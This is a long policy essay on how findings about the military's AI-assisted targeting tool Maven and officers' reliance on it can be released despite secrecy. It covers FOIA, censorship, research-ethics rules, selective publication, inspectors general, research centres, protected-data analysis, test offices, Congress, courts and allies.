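Anyone can request US government records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* quotes the clause that lets agencies refuse if a record is secret under an executive order and "in fact properly classified". A requester can therefore argue in court that officials classified a record only to avoid embarrassment. But judges seldom overrule an agency's prediction that releasing a record would cause damage, and the executive order lets an agency classify an unreleased record even after someone has requested it, if a senior official directs a document-by-document review. Some requests have nonetheless produced records, including the transcript of the Uruzgan attack and, after lawsuits, more than 1,300 assessments of civilian casualties.

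A researcher with a security clearance can see the records but needs permission to describe them. People who receive a US clearance must sign a lifelong secrecy agreement, and those with access to the most sensitive intelligence must submit related writing for review before they publish it. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, surrender his earnings from a book he had not submitted, although the government did not argue in the case that the book revealed any secrets. The executive order on classification lets people with authorised access challenge a classification before an impartial official or panel, but not for documents they must submit for prepublication review. If a number is missing from the published article, readers cannot tell whether it was removed to protect security or to avoid embarrassment.

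University researchers who take Pentagon money for unclassified work are freer to publish. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) allowed them to publish fundamental research done under contract, and it permitted no control other than classification unless a law required one. Under that rule, a Pentagon-funded team could publish an experiment with invented targets even if the results embarrassed the Pentagon.

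Israel controls publication more directly. Under British regulations from 1945, a military censor can ban or cut material on security matters. The Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the censor may intervene only when publication is almost certain to cause substantial harm to security. The censor still banned 1,635 articles and cut parts of 6,265 others in 2024, according to +972 Magazine. Israeli outlets are not allowed to reveal that the censor has changed a story, so readers can't tell whether the censor removed a missing fact or the reporter never had it.

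Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for current and former officials, soldiers and contractors to disclose defence information without authority if the disclosure does damage, for example by making the armed forces less capable. Members of the intelligence services commit an offence if they disclose anything about their intelligence work without authority, even if it does no harm. Journalists and academics who knowingly pass on protected information can also commit an offence if the disclosure is damaging. The act contains no public-interest defence, so an analyst who leaked a targeting tool's error rate could not escape conviction by showing that the leak had saved lives.

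### When a study counts as research

US rules on research with human subjects aim to protect participants, but they also influence who can study targeting. The rules for the military are in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), which defines research as a systematic investigation designed to produce generalisable knowledge. Researchers normally need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to participants.

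The rules on human-subjects research exclude "authorized operational activities" that support defence or intelligence missions, and each agency decides what qualifies. A force could randomise the order of target nominations to improve its own work, call this an operational activity and avoid needing an ethics board's approval. The same trial would look more like research if the force meant to publish a general finding. A trial for internal use is therefore easier to run than one that outsiders can read.

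Journalism and oral history are also exempt when they focus on the particular people interviewed. A reporter can question an analyst about one strike without a board's approval, but an academic who asks 40 analysts the same questions in order to generalise usually needs it.

The military also controls access to its people. The Pentagon's instruction on surveys, *DoDI 1100.13* (Department of Defense, 2015), covers surveys that outside organisations request. The Navy requires review and approval of all its surveys, partly to stop them interfering with operations, according to the U.S. Department of War. The requirement is reasonable for a ship at sea, but it also lets the organisation under study reject researchers' questions.

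Classified studies require extra steps. Guidance from Michigan State University lists an additional Pentagon review for classified research with human subjects and for much of the research done abroad. That review would cover a Pentagon-funded comparison with Ukrainian officers. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Department of Defense (DoD) Regulations for Human Research*, which may follow an older version of the Pentagon's instruction, researchers must tell participants that a study is classified and explain how this affects them. At least one voting member of the board that reviews the study must come from outside the federal government. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence has its own research ethics committee, but the ministry can refuse to publish a study that an ethics committee has approved, because protecting participants and releasing results are separate decisions.

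### Consent under command

A soldier's commander decides on promotions, leave and postings, so an invitation to take part in research can feel like an order. The Pentagon's instruction on human research forbids superiors from influencing the decision and keeps them out of recruitment sessions. These rules protect soldiers better in a large group than in a small one. The director of a compulsory course emailed West Point cadets an invitation to the aircraft experiment, and fewer than half finished it, so many evidently felt free to ignore the email. In a targeting cell of 12, everyone would notice who didn't take part.

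Refusals can also distort the results. Suppose 8 of 20 analysts barely check their targets, and 4 of those 8 decline to take part. The researcher finds 4 careless analysts among 16, or 25 per cent, when the true share is 40 per cent. If a commander pressed everyone to take part, the sample would be complete, but the careless analysts would have good reason to lie.

The researcher's notes would be the greatest risk to operators who took part in a study. An analyst who says "I approved it without looking" may be admitting to negligence in a strike that killed civilians. Any researcher who works for the Pentagon, even as a contractor, may have to report what sounds like a violation of the laws of war. A commander who controls the computers where the notes are stored could also read them. Outside researchers can promise to refuse a commander's request for the notes, but they can't guarantee that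 a court won't order them to hand the notes over.

In Boston College's Belfast Project, interviewers recorded former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland describing their part in the conflict, and promised to keep the tapes secret until the speakers died. In 2011 US prosecutors, acting on a British request, subpoenaed some of the tapes, and US courts ordered the college to hand over several interviews while the speakers were still alive.

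Researchers can reduce the risk of identifying interviewees by never recording names. But the most informative interviews go through one decision in detail, and the date and place of a strike may be enough to identify the person who approved it. If a targeting cell has only one legal adviser, all her colleagues will know who "a legal adviser" is. Researchers should explain the limits of anonymity before the interview, even though some people will then refuse or say less.

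Log studies avoid part of this problem. The federal rules on human subjects protect private information, which includes behaviour that people reasonably expect nobody to record. Officers on a monitored military network can't reasonably expect that, so a review board might let researchers study the logs without each officer's consent. The officers would still need protection from punishment, because without it they would soon learn to click in ways that look careful.

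### Which results get out

Even if every study is honest, the published record will mislead if officials release only the favourable ones. Suppose that eight units each test how a tool affects the share of mistaken nominations that officers approve. The figures are invented, and a minus sign means fewer mistakes:

| | Changes in percentage points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Released | −6, −4, −3, −1 | −3.5 |
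| Withheld | +1, +3, +4, +6 | +3.5 |
| All eight | | 0 |

Suppose a tool makes no difference on average, but the public learns of only four tests, all of which found an improvement. An outsider who checked those four reports line by line would find no fault in them.

Just knowing the number of tests would help. If readers knew that there had been eight, and that officials withheld only those that showed no improvement, they could treat each missing result as zero or worse. The average improvement could then be no more than 1.75 points (14 ÷ 8), half the average in the published tests.

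An official who honestly judges each report only by the damage its release could do may still release mostly successes. The executive order forbids officials to hide mistakes but lets them protect vulnerabilities, and a test in which officers missed half the decoys reveals both a mistake and a vulnerability. A good result also reveals a capability, but officials may want enemies to hear about it because it might deter them.

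The Pentagon's record on Iran fits this pattern but doesn't prove it. In May, Stanley told Congress how many targets had been struck. The findings on Minab were still secret in late November, although an investigation takes longer than a count.

Leaks distort the record towards failures, because people rarely risk prosecution to report an ordinary shift in which the staff checked everything properly. The public therefore hears official reports of software whose plans were valid 97 per cent of the time, and leaked reports of disasters, such as one involving a school full of children. Averaging the two kinds of report wouldn't show what usually happens, because neither officials nor leakers choose cases at random.

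### The military's case for secrecy

Armed forces have good reason to withhold some of these facts. An enemy who knows that a tool recommends people as targets if they score 80 or more, and that changing phones raises the score, can tell its fighters to keep their phones. If it knows that the software misses launchers under a certain kind of netting, it can cover its launchers with that netting.

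Facts about the officers can be just as useful to an enemy. Suppose the enemy builds single-use decoys for $100,000 each to make its opponent waste missiles that cost $2 million each. The software mistakes 60 per cent of the decoys for launchers. If officers catch half of those errors, 30 per cent of the decoys draw a missile, and the enemy spends about $333,000 per missile wasted. If they catch 95 per cent of the errors, only 3 per cent of the decoys draw a missile, and the enemy spends about $3.3 million per missile wasted. An enemy that knew the catch rate could therefore work out whether decoys were worth building. Publishing a low rate would encourage it to build them, though a high rate might deter it.

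The risk varies from one fact to another, and so does the time for which it lasts:

| Fact | Use to an enemy | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|
| Score cut-offs and what raises a score | Keeping people below the cut-off | Until the model or cut-off changes |
| Conditions in which detection fails | Hiding equipment | Until developers fix the fault |
| How often, and at what hours, officers miss errors | Planning and timing decoys | Until training or staffing changes, perhaps years |
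| Whether staff know that a nomination came from AI | Small | Short |
| Number of AI-aided strikes in a finished campaign | Small | Short |

An enemy can learn some of this by watching which decoys get hit, so secrecy often only delays it. Secrecy helps least with software that developers update every few months, while human habits can last much longer. Hawley found that errors like those of the Patriot crews in 2003 were still occurring in tests 14 years later. A force could therefore reasonably keep the rate at which its operators currently catch the tool's errors secret for longer than an old model's error rate.

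But the danger depends on how much detail comes out. An enemy could exploit a report that officers on the night shift miss 40 per cent of false launchers, but could do little with a finding that officers caught as many errors in work labelled as an AI's as in work labelled as a colleague's, even though that finding is central to the dispute about automation bias. The security argument is therefore strong for thresholds in current use and specific weaknesses, but weak for such comparisons and for totals from campaigns that ended years ago.

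Secrecy can also hide a tool's weaknesses from the people who most need to know about them. The gaps in the Patriot crews' training had already shown how dangerous such ignorance can be. In a memo quoted by ExecutiveGov, Feinberg complains of "trapping vital data in stovepipes" inside the Pentagon. If the office that tests Maven doesn't share the results, the analysts who use the software may never learn which of its labels to doubt.

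## Arrangements that let independent findings out

Some findings from secret military records reach the public. How far outsiders can rely on them depends on who chose the topic, who saw the raw data, who controlled publication and what a reader can check.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the topic | Who sees the raw data | Who controls publication | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
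| Inspectors general | The inspector general, sometimes Congress | Their own staff | The inspector general, within classification rules | The objective, sometimes the method and a summary |
| Cleared research centres | Usually the commander or office that pays | The centre's cleared staff | The sponsor | The reasoning in the released part |
| Declassified incident data | Any researcher | Everyone, after release | The researcher | The whole analysis, but not how soldiers wrote the reports |
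| Protected-data analysis | Outsiders, if the host agrees | The host's cleared staff | The host, under rules agreed beforehand | The plan, the code and the totals |
| Test offices | The office, within its legal duties | Its own staff | The office, within classification rules | Published summaries |
| Courts | Whoever sues | Sometimes the judge | The judge, who usually defers to the government | The judgment and any released records |
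| Allied forces | The ally | The ally's staff | The ally, unless it needs a partner's consent | Whatever the ally releases |

### Inspectors general and Maven

An inspector general works inside a government department but investigates it independently of the managers under review. The Pentagon's inspector general could study officers' use of Maven more easily than any outsider, because the Inspector General Act gives the office a right of access to whatever people and materials it considers necessary. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry to protect national security, but the inspector general must then tell Congress. Despite these powers, the inspector general's job is not secure. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

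The office has evaluated Maven three times, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA's Maven integration*. Its 2019 report, on the programme's early development, is classified. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022), released in redacted form, examined whether officials had monitored four contracts and one research agreement as procurement rules required. The officials had done so, but had not documented their methods. The investigators worked remotely because of COVID-19. They used no computer-processed data, so they did not analyse logs of operators' actions.

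The third evaluation was a joint one with the inspector general of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which had taken over Maven's computer vision. According to DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024), its objective was to assess how effectively NGA had integrated Maven into its own intelligence work and fielded it to the rest of the Pentagon. The two offices issued the report in February 2026. DoD OIG offers no redacted version and refers readers to the Freedom of Information Act. The public entry for DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* lists one recommendation and withholds its text. (The Pentagon took "Department of War" as a second title in 2025, hence the new initials.)

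But NGA's inspector general published a summary in its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The summary says that NGA had made significant progress and that its analysts and the combatant commands had begun to use Maven operationally. It also says that NGA had no formal process for setting priorities among Maven's AI capabilities, and the evaluators recommended creating one. The Pentagon's inspector general apparently withholds this same recommendation. The summary appeared because the law requires each inspector general to report to Congress twice a year, which suggests that a reporting duty can bring out harmless parts of a secret report that nobody would otherwise release.

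DoW OIG is checking the status of open recommendations from five earlier reports, including the Maven report and two on quantum technologies (*Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, memo dated 29 June 2026). The follow-up should establish whether NGA has written down its process.

None of these published objectives covers how operators make decisions. NGA could have fielded Maven smoothly even if analysts then approved everything it showed them. The classified reports may discuss those decisions, but nothing in the summary suggests that they do.

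The evaluations are also slow. The third took 17 months, and a month after it came out the Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered oversight of Maven to move from NGA to the Chief Digital and AI Officer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. An official notice reproduced by Soldier Systems (2026) shows that by October the Pentagon had a "Super Intelligence Office" that supports the Maven Smart System. An evaluation of officers' decisions would stay current longer than one of management, because habits of checking can outlast several reorganisations. The inspector general chose the topic of the third evaluation without a request from anyone, and could choose officers' decisions as a topic in the same way.

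### Research centres with clearances

Some research organisations employ people with security clearances and work mainly for the government. One is CNA, a non-profit that includes the Center for Naval Analyses. Larry Lewis, who warned that nobody checks AI-assisted operations afterwards, worked at CNA and for an analysis division of the Joint Staff. His studies of civilian casualties show what this arrangement can achieve.

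US forces in Afghanistan caused what Lewis calls an "unacceptable number" of civilian casualties between 2006 and 2009. They investigated each incident and changed their guidance, but similar incidents kept happening. According to Lewis, quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, this pattern stopped only after military leaders approved the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, a classified outside review that General David Petraeus had requested. A commander who requests a study is more likely to act on it, but also decides which questions the researchers pursue.

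A later study by Lewis compared drones with manned aircraft in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. The government released only the executive summary, which Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013) quotes. Drone strikes caused about as many civilian casualties "per incident" as strikes by manned aircraft, but were "an order of magnitude more likely to result in civilian casualties per engagement". The summary was more believable because this result was unwelcome to the government, which had described drone strikes elsewhere as surgical.

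The summary does not define "incident" or "engagement", and the blog's author could not tell how the two comparisons fitted together. They are compatible if an engagement is any attack and an incident is an attack that harmed civilians. Suppose, with invented numbers, that manned aircraft made 1,000 attacks and drones made 100, and that 10 attacks of each kind harmed four civilians each. Defenders of drones could then cite the equal toll of four per incident, while critics could point out that 10 per cent of drone attacks harmed civilians, compared with 1 per cent of attacks by manned aircraft.

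Readers also cannot see how many attacks the study covered or whether drones had harder targets. Lewis repeated the result in a journal article and a public CNA report on Pakistan. The study, the article and the report all present the same finding, so they do not corroborate each other. Just Security reviewed the Pakistan report in *New study may explode some myths about drones*, but the reviewer could not tell how much of the report rested on classified information.

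A more recent, partly declassified US study examined whether delegating the authority to attack had caused more civilian casualties in the war against Islamic State. The Cipher Brief reports that delegation was not a major factor. The study used confirmed casualties from 2015 to 2017, when the coalition acknowledged only a small share of the deaths that reporters found on the ground. If investigators missed more deaths from strikes that junior commanders approved than from other strikes, the conclusion could be wrong, and outsiders would need the strike-level data to check.

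A research centre with security clearance could answer the main questions about Maven. For others to be able to check its findings, the centre would have to agree with its sponsor before starting that the public version would include definitions, the number of cases and margins of error. Once the campaign is over, publishing these would reveal little that still needs to be secret.

### Declassified incident data

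Outsiders can check far more when a military releases the data itself. Trebbi (2019), in *Quantitative Approaches to Violence, Small Wars, and Insurgencies*, credits much of the growth in statistical research on insurgency to detailed new data. This includes the databases of "significant activities" in Iraq and Afghanistan that US Central Command declassified, which contain soldiers' reports of attacks and other events, with times and places.

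The Empirical Studies of Conflict project collects conflict data and puts them online. Joseph Felter, a Special Forces colonel who later led an advisory team in Afghanistan under the commanding generals, founded it with the Princeton political scientist Jacob Shapiro. According to Stanford FSI's *Empirical Studies of Conflict Project launches data archive*, project members helped secure the release of data on insurgent attacks and aid spending in Iraq. They also found that incidents with civilian casualties in Afghanistan led to more attacks on coalition forces, and briefed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on this finding. The researchers published it even though it was awkward for the Pentagon, which partly funded the work.

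Shaver and Shapiro (2016) used declassified records of tips from Iraqis to coalition forces. Tips fell after government forces inadvertently killed civilians and rose after insurgents did. A force at war would not publish how many people inform for it, but releasing these totals years later did little harm.

These databases record events, so they can't show who nominated a target, what a tool displayed or what an officer rejected. Central Command could release a similar file for its strikes on Islamic State, the campaign in which it first used Maven's algorithms. Each row would cover one strike and give the month, the province, whether an algorithm had contributed to the nomination and what any casualty investigation found. Researchers could then compare civilian harm in AI-aided and other strikes, though the targets might explain any difference, since commanders may have used the software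 for easier or harder ones. The file would still omit rejected nominations, which a study of officers' judgement needs as much as accepted ones. The project might not be the best host for the file, since Palantir donated software licences to its researchers.

### Sending the analysis to the data

Researchers can also analyse records that they never see, under an arrangement called protected-data analysis. For targeting logs, it could work as follows:

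1. The force publishes a list of what the log contains, with some invented rows in the same format.
2. Outside researchers write their code on the invented rows, and register publicly what they will test and how.
3. Classification officials review the empty results tables and decide which figures may leave.
4. Cleared staff run the code on the real log.
5. After an agreed delay, the force releases those figures, rounded and without small counts.

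Medical researchers in England already work much like this. They develop code on dummy patient records using OpenSAFELY, a platform built at Oxford in 2020. The code then runs where the real records are stored, and the platform publishes a log of every run. No armed force is publicly known to offer its targeting logs on similar terms.

The most important step is to have officials review the tables while they are still empty. Officials who have not seen the results can judge only whether a type of figure is dangerous to publish. If they review the tables after the results are in, they may raise security objections to figures because they are embarrassing.

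Even coarse totals can reveal information about a single unit. If one table gives 412 approvals for a month and another gives 409 for every unit except one, anyone can subtract to find that the missing unit approved three. The plan must therefore fix the number of tables in advance, which also stops the researchers from trying dozens of comparisons and reporting only the most striking.

### A study of approval decisions

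The threshold and roll-out designs for logs could run under these rules, but their results depend on circumstances that outsiders can't inspect. A small experiment on stored files would be easier to trust.

Suppose Central Command has the files on 1,200 nominations, including rejected ones, that its software made in a campaign that ended two years ago. Staff alter 120 of the files to include an error that a careful officer could catch, such as placing the target on a clinic. Forty officers who did not serve in the campaign then review 60 files each. Two officers review each file, one with the software's label and score and the other with the same evidence but no label. The researchers' code randomly assigns the versions and gives each officer 30 files with the label and 30 without, so that differences in how strict officers are affect both versions equally. The reviews lead to no attacks,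 and no unit has to switch off its tool.

The results might look like this:

| | Approved with label | Approved without label | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 unaltered files | 72% | 68% | 4 points | 0 to 8 |
| 120 altered files | 35% | 20% | 15 points | 4 to 26 |

In this example the label makes officers approve more of the planted errors, which is automation bias. The force could release only the differences between approval rates. An enemy deciding whether to build decoys needs the actual approval rate, 35 per cent, and can't work it out from a difference of 15 points, because the rates could also be 17 and 2 per cent. The force would have to withhold the confidence intervals (which treat the reviews as independent), because their width depends on the approval rates. It could instead publish the widest possible margin of error for 120 files, about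 13 points either way, which is the same whatever the rates are. A difference of 15 points exceeds that margin, so it shows that the label weakens the officers' checking.

Staff should calculate the differences between approval rates first, then round the differences. If the force rounded the rates to the nearest five before releasing them, both figures for the unaltered files would become 70 per cent and the difference between them would disappear.

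The officers would review old files without the pressure of war, so the study would not measure how often they miss errors in their actual work. But it would combine real officers, a real tool's output and real evidence, which no published experiment has done.

### How the host could still distort it

Meta, the owner of Facebook, had a similar arrangement in 2020. Outside academics designed studies of how its platforms affected the US election and registered their plans, while Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the academics had "independence by permission", because Meta controlled so much of what they could know to ask about. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its news feed during the study, so the feed used as the comparison differed somewhat from the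 ordinary one.

A military host could similarly leave the 50 worst nominations out of the 1,200. To guard against this, the plan should define the set by a rule, such as every nomination between two dates, and the host should publish a hash of the complete file before the random assignment. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from it, but changing even one letter of the file produces a different code. The host therefore could not drop awkward cases unnoticed after publishing the hash, though it could still have dropped them before computing it.

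The host could also pick its 40 best officers, or tell the officers that outsiders were studying over-reliance. Drawing the officers by lot solves the first problem, but the second is harder to solve. Officers who know the purpose of a test will probably check more carefully than usual, so a null result would be weak evidence that the label is harmless.

Finally, the host could run different code or not release the results. With public registration, everyone would at least know that a study had started and when its results were due, so they would notice if none appeared. Outsiders cannot verify that the right code ran on the right file, but an inspector general could, by comparing the file with the original log and rerunning the code. Outsiders would then have to trust the inspector general's statement about those two facts, instead of a whole report they cannot read.

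### Testers with less staff and less time

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, checks the armed services' own testing and reports to Congress every year. The office can insist that ordinary soldiers use a system under realistic conditions, which the Patriot tests showed to be important.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the test office to 46 people. The Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, reported in March 2026 that he had halved the office's staff and closed the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to a copy of a Tom's Hardware article on SoylentNews. The office can no longer watch as many trials closely, and the military has lost a central group of specialists who could have connected a tool's mistakes to the people harmed.

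Testers also have less time. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. If a team began testing how officers work with a model at its release and needed three months, it would finish two months after the officers had started using the model. The strategy also set up a board that can waive testing requirements, except those in statute.

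### What Congress asks for

A statute is therefore the firmest basis for access, but it is not a guarantee. Congress wrote the Civilian Protection Center into law in 2022, but the law did not save the center.

The AI provisions in recent defence authorisation acts, the annual laws that set Pentagon policy, mostly concern autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers of its autonomous weapons directive, and declares targeting and launch authorisation "inherently governmental", according to SoylentNews. The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would forbid autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. Maven meets all these conditions as long as an official approves each strike, even after a very brief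 review. Congress would not learn from these provisions how often officers reject the software's recommendations.

Congress would learn more from a short table of specified figures than from more reports. It required about 1,400 Pentagon reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to Government Accountability Office figures cited by Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told an audience that AI could draft one in five hours instead of 200. The table could show how many targets software and people each nominated, the share of nominations that officers rejected, and the share whose imagery was more than a year old. A 2017 act already required annual figures on civilian casualties from US operations, and Congress could ask for a column showing which strikes involved an AI tool.

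GAO can also collect evidence itself. In 2022 it noted that the Pentagon's inventory of AI projects left out classified ones. For a report published on 14 October 2026, it surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the rest, but a system that nobody monitors may leave no useful log to study. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and to give its responsible-AI council a charter, but neither commitment involves publishing anything about operators.

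International commitments in 2026 were similarly loose. In February, 35 of the 85 governments at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed principles that include sharing information on national oversight of military AI where security allows. The United States and China did not sign.

### Courts and allies

Courts can force officials to release records they would not volunteer, such as the tapes that preserved the Vietnam hamlet scores. But judges rule only on the cases that people bring, and they seldom challenge a claim of secrecy. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians who died in it. The Court did not read the report before ruling. The families obtained the report around 2000, and it described maintenance failures and contained no obvious military secrets.

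An ally may hold the same data and be more willing to share it. The coalition in Afghanistan refused to release further figures on civilian casualties after 2011, but in January 2014 Britain's Ministry of Defence gave its copy of the data for 2010 to 2013 to the psychologist Neil Shortland and let him share it, as Science (2014) reported. Outsiders could then compare the 2010 figures with those in an earlier release. The coalition had since raised its count of the civilian casualties it caused that year by 15 per cent and lowered its count of those caused by insurgents by 7 per cent, so the earlier figures had understated the coalition's share.

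Allies can also be a weak source when they depend on a partner's intelligence. A Dutch air strike on a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in 2015 killed at least 70 civilians. An independent commission reported in 2025 that the Netherlands had relied too much on American information. The commission had official backing, but it had not seen video of the aftermath that the defence ministry had believed lost and found soon after the report.

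NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025. A member state could run the file-review study with its own officers on targets from an exercise, where the organisers know what every target was and no American intelligence is involved. The result would apply first to that country's officers, whose training and rules may differ from Central Command's, but other members could repeat the study with the same files.
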